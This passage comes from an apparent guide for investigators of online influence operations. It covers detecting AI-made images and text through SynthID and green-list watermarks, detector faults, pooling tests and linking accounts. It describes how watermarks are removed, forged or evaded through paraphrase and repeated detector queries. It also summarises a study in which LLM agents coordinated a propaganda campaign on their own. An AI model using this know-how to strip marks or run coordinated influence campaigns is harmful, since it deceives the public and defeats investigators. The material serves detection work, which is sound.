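The image was clearly fake. Noem's earlier version showed the alteration, a lawyer who had been at the scene confirmed that Levy Armstrong had not cried, and a White House spokesperson defended the post as a meme. Only the finding about the generator depended on Gemini, and after the third test nobody outside Google could support that finding.

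### The fault that Lead Stories found

Lead Stories, an American fact-checking site, identified a different Gemini fault that summer. While checking a video, its staff got contradictory answers about the same file in different chats. Schenk describes the experiment that followed in *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results*. He had Gemini create a picture and a short video of a robot, and he took a photograph and a video of a fact-checker. He then opened four chats, uploaded a marked or an unmarked file to each, and asked about SynthID. In each chat he then uploaded a file of the other type and asked again.

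In all four chats, Gemini gave the second file the first file's result. It reported a real photograph as watermarked after checking an AI picture, and an AI video as unmarked after checking real footage. The error also occurred across media types, with Gemini missing the watermark in a video after checking an unmarked image. Colleagues reproduced the error with other files. On 16 July 2026, Google told Lead Stories that it had rolled out a fix worldwide, and the site's own tests appeared to confirm this.

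This fault doesn't fully explain what happened in January, because Gemini's first answer to The Intercept did distinguish between the files. Still, it means some fact-checks from before the fix deserve another look, especially if someone ran several pictures through one chat. Schenk suspects that building the detector into a chatbot caused the confusion. OpenAI's separate website would avoid that risk, and Google's SynthID Detector should too.

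A separate website can still be wrong. Two weeks after the SynthID Detector opened to the public, the British fact-checker Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's tool had flagged five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted the images denied this, and Google then updated the tool. The update suggests that the tool needed correcting, though a politician may also not know that an assistant had tidied a picture with an AI tool.

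### The McConnell picture

The best-known success involved US senator Mitch McConnell, who went to hospital on 14 June 2026 and was then rarely seen in public. In early July, a picture that seemed to show him in a hospital bed, covered in tubes, spread on Reddit and X. The fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID watermark in it on 8 July, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the watermark had survived screenshots on both platforms.

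The picture probably came from one of OpenAI's tools, although those headlines could lead readers to think a Google tool made it. Payne (2026), in *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*, used OpenAI's checker to test what appears to be the same image, from a post on X dated 7 July, and found a SynthID mark associated with OpenAI.

Besides checking the watermark, Payne pointed out tubes that led nowhere, waxy skin and distorted monitors, and found no credible news report to match the picture. Snopes uses SynthID in practically all its stories about fake images because the check is convenient, but advises people to look for other evidence as well.

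The problem was reversed a few days later, when a photograph of McConnell in a rehabilitation centre with his wife appeared on 12 July and social media users called it AI-generated or old. Finding no watermark would not have settled the question. McCullough (2026) instead consulted several digital forensics experts for *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The experts found no evidence of AI generation, and PolitiFact found no earlier copy online.

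### Running the test on Marta's picture

The investigator has the corridor picture as she saved it from Marta's account, with its hash. Before testing it, she prepares two controls. She generates a marked picture of a corridor with a tool that adds SynthID, and she takes an unmarked photo of a real corridor on a phone with its AI editing features switched off. She posts both from a test account to the platform where Marta posted, then saves them the same way she saved Marta's picture.

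The controls need to go through the same steps as the corridor picture, including posting. If the detector misses the marked control after posting, a negative result for Marta's picture is almost no evidence that it lacks a watermark. If the detector flags the unmarked control, she cannot use a positive result until she knows why. A control straight from the image tool would show only that the detector works on unaltered files.

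The analyst tests each file in its own session, opening a new chat or reloading the page in between. She does not test collages, because Google warns against uploading several images as one. If she has only a screenshot, she should crop it tightly around the picture, because surrounding page elements make detection less accurate. She runs all three tests twice, which in Gemini uses six of the roughly ten image checks available per day.

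Repeating the test catches faults in the software around the detector, such as those The Intercept and Lead Stories encountered, but not the decoder's own mistakes, because the same decoder will normally give the same file the same score. Using a second company's checker helps a little more. If the SynthID Detector and OpenAI's site both find an OpenAI mark, a mix-up in one website is unlikely to explain the result, although both use Google's technology and may share its errors.

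Finally, she saves the exact question, the complete answer, the name of the tool, the date and time, and the hash of the file she uploaded. A screenshot of a green or red label is not enough. OpenAI's API suits this work because it returns a short text record with the time of the check and, for some files, the model and time of generation. The date matters because companies can update a decoder at any time, so a colleague who repeats the test later may get a different answer even if neither of them made a mistake.

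Gemini reports which parts of a video clip contain a watermark, which could expose an AI-generated scene inserted into real footage. Google cautions that a segment reported as watermarked may be only partly marked, so an analyst should record the times Gemini gives and watch those parts closely.

### Removing a mark

Ordinary handling can remove SynthID but seldom does. Silverman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *Good news on the AI slop front*, tested Gemini on ten lightly edited screenshots of pictures made with it, and it recognised all ten. A student of theirs then heavily cropped another Gemini picture and distorted its pixels, and Gemini no longer gave the right answer. In a small test for eWeek, OpenAI's checker recognised an original ChatGPT picture but missed a screenshot of it. The Reuters test of cropped Meta pictures suggested that other companies' marks may be weaker.

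Each of these tests used only a few files, so they support a rough expectation that a mark survives a repost and a light crop but may not survive a deliberate attempt to remove it. In May 2026 Indicator noted that websites already claimed to remove SynthID marks. These sites may not work, but an operator who pays for one has at least thought about detection.

A watermark is harder to remove for someone who can only upload files and see the detector's results than for someone who has a copy of the decoder, or the same picture before and after marking. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible. They aim to make attacks from the outside impractical at scale, and keep Google's networks private partly for that reason. They also trained the system to withstand some freely available programs that redraw a picture with another AI model, but only the weaker ones.

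Public detectors let a journalist in La Paz test a recording without applying for access, but they also let an attacker check whether a removal attempt worked. Companies limit the number of checks to slow attackers down. Reporting a plain yes or no instead of a score gives attackers less to work with, though it also gives investigators less information.

### What a positive result supports, and how a planted mark would look

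In the SynthID-O test, the decoder flagged 99.98% of marked pictures and 0.1% of unmarked ones. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1,000, which few other signs in a picture come close to. If only 100 of every 10,000 pictures in a feed contained SynthID, the decoder would find practically all 100 and wrongly flag about ten others, so a flagged picture would still have about a 91% chance of containing the mark.

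In practice the ratio is probably lower, because faults like those in Gemini cause errors that laboratory tests don't include. It also applies only to the claim that a particular company's tool processed the picture. OpenAI stresses that the mark does not show how much its tools changed, who used them or why. Russian and Chinese operators both use American tools, so the company's nationality does not indicate the operator's.

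Forging a SynthID mark on a picture presents obstacles that removing one does not. Gowal and colleagues trained the encoder to make each mark depend on the picture, so that a pattern lifted from one image should fail on another. A company can also keep fingerprints of the pictures it generates and accept a mark only if the picture matches a stored fingerprint. But Google's encoder determines the mark, so if someone learns to forge an old version, Google cannot recall the genuine pictures already in circulation that carry it.

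An operator can also discredit a real photograph without forging a watermark. The trivial AI edit that could discredit the real nurse's photograph through its credential may also add a watermark, which a detector would correctly report.

The investigator's best defence is to find the earliest copy. If the nurse posted her photograph without a watermark on Monday, and a marked version first appeared on Wednesday from an account accusing her, the order of events suggests that the accuser added the watermark. The nurse may still have the original on her phone. The two versions should be almost identical, down to the shadows and the passing patient, which would be very hard to explain if an AI tool had invented the scene. If only the marked version is in circulation, the investigator can ask the AI tool's company whether its stored fingerprints or records match the picture, and what the user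 uploaded to make it. Finding no match doesn't prove that the watermark was forged, since the company may keep such data only for a limited time.

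## Testing text for watermarks

The words under Marta's picture may also carry a watermark, if a chatbot that marks its output wrote them. Text has much less room for a watermark than a picture does, because an encoder can change millions of pixels by tiny amounts, while a post has only a few dozen words, and words can't be changed by tiny amounts. A text watermark can only use the model's choices between equally good words. Each choice is a weak hint, so a detector has to add up many of them.

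### The green list

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, set out a method that researchers still use as a yardstick for newer ones. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and chooses them from a vocabulary of 50,000 or more. Before each choice it gives every token a score, and software turns the scores into probabilities. The watermark changes this process as follows:

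1. Software runs the previous token through a hash function to get a number.
2. That number sets the starting point of a random number generator, which sorts the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list holds a fixed share of all tokens, γ.
3. The software adds a bonus, δ, to the score of every green token.
4. The model picks the next token at random from the adjusted probabilities.

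The same previous token always produces the same two lists, so anyone who knows the hash function and the random number generator can rebuild the lists for a finished text and count its green tokens without access to the model.

Suppose the model is equally likely to choose "crowded" or "packed", and only "packed" is green. A bonus of 2 raises the chance of "packed" from 50% to 88%. The bonus has almost no effect when the model is nearly certain of the next word. If the model gives "minister" a 99.9% chance and "minister" is red, that chance falls to 99.3% at worst. A stricter version in the same paper bans red tokens, which could stop a model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".

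Someone who has never seen the lists will still hit green tokens by luck, about γT of them in a text of T tokens. The detector compares the actual number, G, with that expectation:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

The denominator is the standard deviation, the usual size of chance variation in the count. A z of 2 means the text has two standard deviations more green tokens than expected by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues treat a text as marked if z is above 4, which should happen by chance in about three of every 100,000 unmarked texts.

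One example in the paper has only 36 tokens, but 28 are green, compared with the nine expected by chance. In a larger test, OPT-1.3B, a small open model, continued about 500 news texts for 200 tokens each. With half the vocabulary green, 98.4% of the continuations passed the threshold at a bonus of 2, and 76.7% did at a bonus of 1. The detector flagged none of the unmarked texts, although 500 texts are too few to confirm a false-positive rate of three in 100,000. The marked texts it missed were mostly predictable ones, such as match reports in a fixed format or passages the model had memorised.

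### SynthID-Text and its tournament

SynthID-Text, Google's text watermark, which Anthropic has adapted for Claude, shares a name with the image system but works differently. The green list method changes the model's probabilities. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) explains that SynthID-Text, in its normal setting, leaves those probabilities unchanged and changes only how the software draws from them.

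For each new token, the software hashes the last four tokens together with a secret key. It uses the result to give every token in the vocabulary a random-looking row of ones and zeros. The software then draws a set of candidates from the model's usual probabilities, with repeats allowed, and pairs them off. In the first round, a candidate whose first digit is one beats a candidate whose first digit is zero, and ties are broken at random. The second round uses the second digit, and so on until one candidate remains, which becomes the next token. Three rounds need eight candidates. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, which would need about a billion, so they also give a version that works on the probabilities directly.

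A detector with the key rebuilds the flips and averages them over all T tokens and all m rounds:

Score = (1/mT) Σₜ Σₗ gₗ(xₜ, rₜ)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, rₜ is the number from the hash, and gₗ is the token's flip for round l. Unmarked text should average 0.5, and marked text should score higher.

The average rises more when the model had more choice. Let c be the chance that two draws from the model produce the same token. If they do, the winner's flip averages 0.5, because both candidates are the same. If they differ, the winner has a one unless both flips were zero, which gives an average of 0.75. The first round therefore lifts the average to 0.75 − c/4. With two equally likely words, c is 0.5 and the average is 0.625. With one word at 90% and another at 10%, c is 0.82 and the average is about 0.545.

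The first round also leaves less to choose between, since its winners are more alike than the original candidates, so each later round adds less. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) proves that this happens in every existing layered watermark that leaves the model's probabilities intact. In its experiments, making each layer weaker improved detection and robustness because it left more choice for later layers.

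Google tested SynthID-Text with real users before adopting it. It sent a random share of questions to a Gemini model with the watermark and an equal number to one without, and analysed about 20 million responses. The share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01% and the share of thumbs-down ratings by 0.02%, and both differences were well within what chance would produce. The trial tested whether users would notice a loss of quality, not how often a detector would find the watermark in text that people had posted.

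Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, ran Google's public code on two open-weight models and measured detection at different text lengths, with the threshold set so that 1% of unmarked answers would test positive. The detector caught 39% of marked answers at 200 tokens. At 400 tokens it caught 56% on one model and 59% on the other. A positive result at 200 tokens therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 39, which is useful but far below the roughly 1,000 that Google's figures imply for pictures. A negative result at that length is nearly worthless, because 61% of marked answers also test negative.

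The detector did little better than guessing on computer code. Code leaves a model few choices about what to write next, and between a quarter and a third of the samples were identical with and without the watermark. A text watermark would therefore do little to link a script such as "fake_news_3.py" to the model that wrote it.

The figures for prose may understate how well the companies can detect their own watermarks. Nemecek and colleagues scored text using the plain average, but Google also supplies a trained detector. Nobody outside Google or Anthropic knows how strongly those companies watermark their text.

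The trained detector doesn't make its expected false positive rate explicit, which is a problem for anyone who wants to make an accusation. *TextSeal* (2026), a paper on a newer watermark, replaces it with a test of the same form as Kirchenbauer's, Z = (S − Nμ₀)/(σ₀√N), where S is the total score, N is the number of items scored, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of one item's score in unmarked text. This z-score makes the expected rate of false positives explicit. The paper points out that in legal or regulatory use, a false positive can amount to a wrongful accusation.

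### One short post, and forty of them

Marta's post has 30 tokens, or a little over 20 words. Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green and marked text comes out 40% green. If a marked chatbot wrote the post, it will have about 12 green tokens, compared with 7.5 expected in unmarked text, so z is 1.9. About one in 20 unmarked posts of that length will also have 12 or more green tokens, so the result is no basis for an accusation.

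A watermark is easier to detect in longer text because the surplus of green tokens grows in proportion to T, while chance variation grows only with √T. At 40% green, a text reaches a z of 4 at about 134 tokens, or roughly 100 words. Few social media posts are that long, but an investigator can take one post from each of forty accounts in a campaign, add up the tokens and the green tokens, and calculate a single z.

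| What she tests | Tokens counted | Green expected | Green found | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One marked post | 30 | 7.5 | 12 | 1.9 |
| Forty different posts, all marked | 1,200 | 300 | 480 | 12 |
| Forty different posts, eight of them marked | 1,200 | 300 | 336 | 2.4 |
| Forty copies of one post, every copy counted | 1,200 | 300 | 480 | 12 |
| Forty copies of one post, counted once | 30 | 7.5 | 12 | 1.9 |

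Forty posts that each give evidence too weak to report can together give overwhelming evidence, with a z of 12, if the chatbot wrote all of them. If only one post in five is marked, z drops to 2.4. That mixture is realistic because operators switch between companies' models, write some posts themselves and fill out their feeds with material from elsewhere. With one marked post in five, the investigator would need about 112 posts to reach a z of 4.

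She could also test only the accounts whose posts are more likely to be watermarked. If eight of the forty accounts joined the platform on the same afternoon, their posts alone would give a z of 5.4. She has to choose the group before she sees any scores, because pooling the eight highest-scoring of forty unwatermarked posts would give a z of nearly 4 by chance.

The mark assumed in the table is also stronger than the one Nemecek and colleagues measured. Their detection rate of 39% at 200 tokens corresponds to an average z of about 2, compared with 4.9 under the table's assumptions. With a mark that weak, pooling forty fully marked posts would give a z of perhaps 4 or 5, and if only one post in five were marked, there would be no usable signal. The conversion is rough, but it suggests that pooling needs hundreds of posts when the mark is this faint.

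Even a high pooled z shows only that the group's text includes one company's output, which remains weak evidence that the accounts belong together.

Pooling also needs a score for each post, but companies usually give out only a verdict. Counting verdicts is a cruder substitute. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of unmarked posts, five or more flags among forty different unmarked posts would occur by chance about once in 20,000 tries. But this calculation depends on the 1% figure, and according to Nemecek and colleagues, no company has disclosed how it calibrates its text detector.

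### Copied posts

Campaigns copy and paste text, but the formula for z assumes that every token is new evidence. Forty copies of one post contain no more evidence than a single copy, yet a test that counts them all gives a z of 12, which implies odds of more than 10³² to one against a chance result.

People also copy slogans written by hand. Suppose a nurses' union writes a 30-token message without AI and forty members paste it. One such message in 20 has at least 12 green tokens by chance, and the naive test would then classify the members' posts as machine-written with near-total certainty. For such messages, the false positive rate would be at least 1 in 20 instead of the intended 3 in 100,000.

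Kirchenbauer and colleagues noticed a smaller version of this problem within a single text. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human article that repeats the name many times will score too high. They count each sequence of tokens only once, a remedy that extends naturally to a collection of posts. A sequence is two tokens for the green list and five for SynthID-Text as published, because SynthID-Text scores a token based on that token and the four before it.

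The same rule applies to posts that are only partly alike. If forty posts share their first ten tokens and differ in the other twenty, about 810 tokens count instead of 1,200, and z falls from 12 to just under 10. Text from automated pipelines needs this correction even when nobody has pasted anything. A fixed key makes a model's answers to the same request more alike, and GTG-54002's software repeatedly sent Claude the same standard requests.

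An investigator who receives a pooled result from a company should therefore ask whether the detector removed repeated sequences across the whole collection, and how many distinct tokens were left.

### Editing, paraphrase and translation

The watermark in a long article can survive heavy editing by hand. In the original green-list scheme, changing one token affects the color of at most two, the new one and the one after it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated the worst case for a text of 1,000 tokens, all green, in which someone who knows the lists changes 200. At least 600 tokens stay green, compared with about 500 expected by chance, so the z-score is still at least 6.3.

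A 30-token post has no watermark evidence to spare. SynthID-Text is also more sensitive to each edit, because changing one token alters the four-token window for each of the next four and can spoil the evidence from all five. An operator who changes three or four words to suit local slang may erase half of the post's weak signal without trying to evade detection.

The studies that Nemecek and colleagues reviewed found that watermarks survive small edits and mixing with human text as long as enough marked tokens remain, that paraphrasing by a second model substantially weakens the signal in each token, and that translation removes it. One theoretical result shows that anyone who can judge a text's quality and generate rewrites can remove any watermark that does not harm quality. Claims of easy removal still need testing. A tool that promised to strip Claude's watermark collected more than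 ten thousand stars on the software site GitHub within a week of Anthropic's announcement, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

Whether a translation carries a watermark depends on which model translates it. Anthropic says that a translation by Claude carries the mark, because Claude chooses every word. The Burke operators prompted ChatGPT in Russian and received English, so a watermark active at the time would have marked the English text they published. If they had asked for Russian text and used another company's translator, the watermark would have been lost. Results on how well watermarks work across languages are mixed. Dathathri and colleagues found that SynthID-Text performed consistently across languages, while evaluations of watermarks in 11 languages, cited by Nemecek and colleagues, found uneven quality and detection.

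Translation can also watermark innocent people's posts. If the real nurse writes her complaint in her first language and asks Claude to translate it into English, her post will be as thoroughly marked as anything Marta's operators generate. If she just asks Claude to correct her grammar, only the corrections can carry the mark, and there may be too few of them for it to be detected.

### Text that carries another model's mark

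Dathathri and colleagues list theft and forgery of watermarks among the open weaknesses of their method. An attacker who sees enough marked text can count which tokens tend to follow which, and so learn the lists without the key. Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimate that a complete reconstruction takes about 2.5 billion tokens if each list depends on one previous token. A partial copy would need fewer. If each list depends on four previous tokens, the same formula gives about 3 × 10²³, more text than an attacker could collect. Longer windows therefore protect against forgery, but they also make the watermark more sensitive to editing, as described above.

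Susser and colleagues point out that most current schemes use the same key to mark text and to detect the mark. Anyone who has the detector itself can therefore also produce forgeries, without having to reconstruct the key.

An easier way for an operator to get text with Claude's mark is to ask Claude for it. To discredit a real person, the operator can have the chatbot rewrite that person's post and circulate the marked version. As with the nurse's photograph, the best defence is the earlier, original post.

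### Who holds the keys

Each company holds its own key and can test only for its own mark, and no shared service tests for all of them. Anthropic's Claude detector is still open only to selected organisations, and Stellman (2026) notes in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people cannot test for the mark.

Without the key, it is hard to tell whether a model watermarks its text at all. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to do so for Claude with a published method. The tester repeatedly has the model write a string of digits and then choose one of four words. If a watermark uses the digits to influence the word choice, each string should bias the answers in its own way. The method detected SynthID-Text on a small open model, but ten versions of the test detected no watermark on Claude Fable 5.1, whose text Anthropic says it watermarks.

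The watermark could still have been present when the test failed. SynthID-Text skips marking when a sequence of tokens recurs, to avoid repetitive text. Desyatirikov showed on the open model that if the software also counts sequences in the user's prompt as already seen, the watermark is inactive only in the places the test checks.

A redesigned test found a strong shift in Fable's answers and almost none in two sibling models that Anthropic had not yet marked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and the refusals were uneven across the strings, which broke a condition Desyatirikov had set in advance. An unmarked open model also later showed a shift just as large. After Anthropic extended marking to the siblings, one of them developed a shift of the same size. This favours a watermark as the explanation, but the planned test remains inconclusive. A newsroom cannot expect to settle the matter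 when a dedicated audit with thousands of queries could not.

One argument for keeping detectors closed is that open access makes watermarks easier to remove. Huang, Raffel and colleagues (2026), in *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models*, describe an influencer who edits AI-written political content and queries the detector until it no longer detects the watermark. They also warn that anyone with unrestricted access to a detector could invade a person's privacy by scanning their public posts to learn which subjects they need AI help with, then use that knowledge for phishing or to damage their reputation.

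Nemecek and colleagues, however, object that with a closed detector, the company calibrates the tool, decides who may use it and settles disputes about its own results. A person whose writing is wrongly flagged can challenge the finding only through the company that produced it. Companies' assurances about their watermarks are also hard to check. Anthropic states that its watermark contains nothing that identifies a customer, but a company could give each customer a different key and identify the customer by which key matches, and no outside test would reveal this.

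Such tracing would be feasible for longer texts. A company with a million customer keys would have to test them all, so it would need a higher threshold, a z of about 5.6, to keep the overall risk of a false match at 1%. If 40% of the tokens are green, that takes about 260 tokens, or nine of Marta's posts. Susser and colleagues think personal watermarks are much less realistic for text than for video, because text offers so little choice. That is right for one post but less reassuring for an account's whole output, which may be long enough to trace.

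The fear that covert operators will remove watermarks is a fairly weak reason to keep a text detector private, because an operator can paraphrase everything with an open-weight model without consulting a detector. Releasing the watermark key would be a mistake because it would make watermarks trivial to forge, but a company can run a detector on its own servers without revealing the key. Google and OpenAI already run public image detectors this way, with limits on use. A similar service for text could require a minimum length, watch for users who submit many slight variants of one passage, and return scores only to accredited investigators.

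Huang and colleagues propose a finer control, a system that labels each output by subject and issues detection keys that work only for certain subjects. An election monitor might hold a key that works on political content but not on anyone's medical questions. They have built a prototype, but the method depends on text with many possible word choices and a classifier that labels it reliably. Short posts offer fewer choices and are harder to classify.

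Susser and colleagues would rather use text watermarks to measure AI-generated text in aggregate than to judge individual posts. They compare this to wastewater testing, which shows how far a disease has spread in a town without diagnosing anybody. A weak watermark is adequate for estimating how much of a platform's text came from one company's models, and its removal from a few posts hardly matters. An investigator needs a verdict on a particular group of accounts, rather than on each post or the whole platform. Pooling the group's posts suits that purpose, as long as nobody treats the result as proof against any single account.

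### Classifiers and writing style

An AI-text classifier estimates from the text alone whether a machine wrote it. Some classifiers learn from examples of human and machine writing, and others measure how predictable each word is to a language model. Neither kind needs a watermark key or help from the company behind the chatbot, so an investigator can try one on text from open-weight models, such as CopyCop's articles.

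Classifiers rely on an unintended difference between human and machine writing, which may shrink as models improve. OpenAI withdrew its own classifier in 2023 because of low accuracy. Paraphrasing the text or asking the chatbot for a different style can defeat classifiers. Dathathri and colleagues add that classifiers perform poorly on kinds of text they were not trained on, so one that does well on student essays may still do poorly on replies on X.

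Classifiers also wrongly flag non-native writers of English more often than native ones, because a smaller vocabulary makes writing more predictable. This is especially damaging in this field because foreign operators often pose as immigrants or members of a diaspora, and a classifier is most likely to be wrong about the real people they imitate. A watermark test does not penalise simple vocabulary in the same way, since a secret key determines which words are green and a plain word is as likely to be green as a rare one. The test may still detect watermarks better in some languages than in others.

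Dathathri et al. and Nemecek et al. give no error rate for posts of a sentence or two, and figures for longer texts do not carry over. An investigator who wants to use a classifier on Marta's network has to measure its errors herself. She can collect posts from the same platform, in the same language and of similar length, from before 2020, when hardly anyone could have used a chatbot to write them. The sample should include plenty of posts by second-language writers. If the classifier flags none of 300 posts, she can be about 95% confident that its false alarm rate on such posts is below 1%. If it flags thirty, a flag on Marta's post is very weak evidence that a chatbot wrote it.

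Even when a classifier's error rate is known, its verdicts are harder to pool than watermark scores because its errors are not independent. For example, forty genuine posts by members of one immigrant association may share the same plain style, and a classifier that misclassifies one will probably misclassify many.

Analysis of writing style looks for patterns typical of AI models and of individual authors. Anthropic mentions two signs of AI writing, frequent use of the construction "this isn't [X], it's [Y]" and heavy use of the word "quietly". These signs are easy to check for, but operators such as GTG-84006 take care to remove them. People also pick up phrases from the AI text they read, which makes the signs less reliable over time.

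An author's habits, such as a recurring misspelling or an odd way of writing dates, used to be a good way to link anonymous texts. A chatbot removes many of these habits and gives unrelated customers the same even prose, so similar style across sixty-one accounts may show only that they used the same tool. Habits that remain after a chatbot has edited the text deserve more attention. The phrase "Svetofor coalition" on the Burke Institute's website was useful because no English-language chatbot habit would explain it.

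## Linking accounts to each other and to an operator

A watermark on Marta's picture can lead an investigator to an AI company, and a pooled text test can show that a group of accounts used the same chatbot, but neither shows that one firm runs the accounts. To show that, the investigator has to find something the accounts share that unrelated people would hardly ever share.

Research on coordination assumes that genuine users show some individuality in what they post and when. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) describes how analysts use this assumption. They draw a network that joins each account to its actions, such as posting a particular link or sharing a particular picture, and then connect accounts that have many actions in common. The resulting "latent coordination network" can expose a group whose members look ordinary individually.

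*Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out that not every coordinated pattern comes from manipulation. Forty members of a nurses' union may post the same slogan and photograph within an hour because they all received the same email.

### Which shared features are worth most

Suppose a million accounts post about the regional election, and the marketing firm runs Marta's and sixty others. The investigator searches for accounts that share a feature with Marta's. If that feature is the use of a popular AI image tool, and 30% of ordinary users also use it, the search returns about 300,000 unrelated accounts along with the firm's sixty, so a match has about a one in 5,000 chance of belonging to the firm. If only one ordinary user in 100,000 has the feature, the search returns about ten unrelated accounts along with the sixty, and the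 chance is six in seven.

The table ranks common links by this test, starting with those unrelated users would share least often. The order is approximate because each link's strength depends on the explanation in the middle column.

| What the accounts share | How unrelated users could come to share it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| One software installation, or one customer's records | An agency or reseller serves them all | Very strong |
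| The same parent file in the manifests of different pictures | Both edited a picture that was already public | Strong if nobody had published the parent |
| An unusual template, with the same odd wording or layout | Someone sold, leaked or copied it | Strong |
| Domains that one customer registered in a batch | A web designer set them up for several clients | Fairly strong |
| An identical file hash | Anyone can download and repost a picture | Strong before the picture was public, weak afterwards |
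| Repeated posting at the same moments | Breaking news, or scheduling software that posts on the hour | Moderate, and stronger with each repetition |
| Reposts of the same accounts | Supporters follow the same politicians | Weak alone |
| The same hosting company | Thousands of sites use it | Weak |
| The same popular AI tool | Millions of people use it | Very weak |

Manifests can link edited versions of a picture even when their hashes differ. If the firm's designer makes twelve versions of one corridor picture, each version's manifest may list the same parent and the identifier of the parent's own manifest. Because platforms strip most manifests, this works mainly for files from campaign websites and email attachments.

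A template can link a campaign to its makers' other work. Anthropic found that the Kenyan operator who ordered tweets in batches of fifty had used the same template, word for word, to advertise retail brands under a marketing persona. One of those promotions put a link in every fifth post. An investigator who noticed that pattern in both the retail and political posts could connect the political accounts to a marketer, but would still not know who had commissioned the political work.

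Several weak links between accounts add up to strong evidence only if they have separate causes. For example, union members may post the same slogan and picture at the same time because they all received the same email. An analyst who treats these as three separate coincidences will be far too confident in the link. Before combining links, she should ask whether one innocent event could have produced them all.

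### How easily an operator can remove the links

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested what happens to such links when a language model writes the posts. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the conflicts in Gaza and Iran in 2025. They had a model write campaigns about invented events and mixed these into the real messages. Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 false channels, which published ten ordinary posts a day as cover and one or four posts that pushed the story.

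The detectors scored each channel on how closely it matched others. The figures below are the chance that a randomly chosen false channel scored higher than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the detector compares | Careless campaign | Campaign that adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 when channels paste one text | 0.36–0.53 when each channel rewords it |
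| Posts in the same two minutes | 0.95–0.97 when all post within five minutes | 0.42–0.54 when posts spread over six hours |
| Shared links | 1.00 when posts carry a link | No use without one |
| Similar wording | 0.86–0.93 for stories with distinctive names | 0.74–0.80 for vague stories |
| Similar meaning, across languages | 1.00 at four campaign posts a day | 0.87–0.94 at one vague post a day |

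Despite the score of 0.94, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels in those quiet campaigns would have found at most one false channel. Genuine channels that relay the same news agencies resembled one another even more closely than the false ones did. In the hardest case, catching 80% of the false channels meant also flagging 16.6% of the genuine ones, or about thirty genuine channels for every eight false ones. The detector wrongly flagged 30% of the channels devoted to alternative geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. Some of these groups were small, but a detector with that setting would mostly flag channels from particular political communities.

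The scores also have to allow for how much each channel posts. If channels *i* and *j* published *n*ᵢ and *n*ⱼ original messages and *c* pairs of them matched, Antonakaki and Ioannidis measured the tie as

w = c / √(nᵢ nⱼ)

When match counts are adjusted for message volume, two news channels with 900 messages each and 30 matches score about 0.03, while two small channels with 100 messages each and 20 matches score 0.2. Without this adjustment, large news channels covering the same events had ranked above the campaigns.

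Many real operators don't take even these simple precautions. Before Moldova's 2025 election, the research group OpenMinds looked for bots in the comments on 88 Telegram channels. It searched for very high volume, regular timing, repetition and activity across several channels, then checked each suspect by hand. In the final data, 584 of about 30,000 accounts were bots, and they wrote 14.5% of the comments. Some of the comments were visibly garbled. In *An Agentic Operationalization of DISARM for FIMI Investigation on Social Media*, Tseng, Fernandez Toledano and colleagues (2026) later gave the data to an AI agent that proposed suspicious patterns and tested them with database queries. The agent found more than 30 Russian bots that the original investigation had missed, so AI can help investigators find links as well as help operators hide them.

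### Agents that coordinate without a script

Rewording and staggering posts still takes an operator who plans to do it. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), from the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute and other universities, studied what AI agents would do if they had to work out their own tactics. They simulated a social network modelled on X with fifty agents, all running the open-weight model Llama 3.3. Ten were operators told to promote a candidate and spread a hashtag. The other forty, half of them sympathetic to the campaign, played ordinary users with profiles based on real Twitter users.

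The researchers compared three setups, running each three times for 50 rounds. In the first, the operators knew only the goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they also met every five rounds to review results and propose tactics, and a separate agent ranked the best five.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Strategy meetings | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
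| Operators' reposts that went to other operators | 82% | 96% | 94% | Not applicable |
| Possible links among operators that existed | 74% | 89% | 89% | Not applicable |
| Similarity of posts, from 0 to 1 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in what they reposted, from 0 to 1 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

The operators coordinated almost as closely when they knew who their teammates were as when they held meetings. They also copied what worked. One explained a repost by noting that several teammates had already engaged with the message. Ballon (2026) reports in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* that a later run with 500 agents gave consistent results and that The Web Conference 2026 accepted the paper.

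The claim that the agents coordinated without instructions needs some qualification. According to the paper's main text, they received no explicit guidelines for coordinating, but the appendix describes the prompt that names the teammates as adding "explicit instructions for coordination". The goal-only setup is therefore better evidence, and there 82% of the operators' reposts were already of one another's posts. Even that may not reflect teamwork, since ten agents told to spread one hashtag will naturally favour posts that contain it. Ten agents also have only 90 possible one-way links between them, which leaves little room for differences between the setups to appear.

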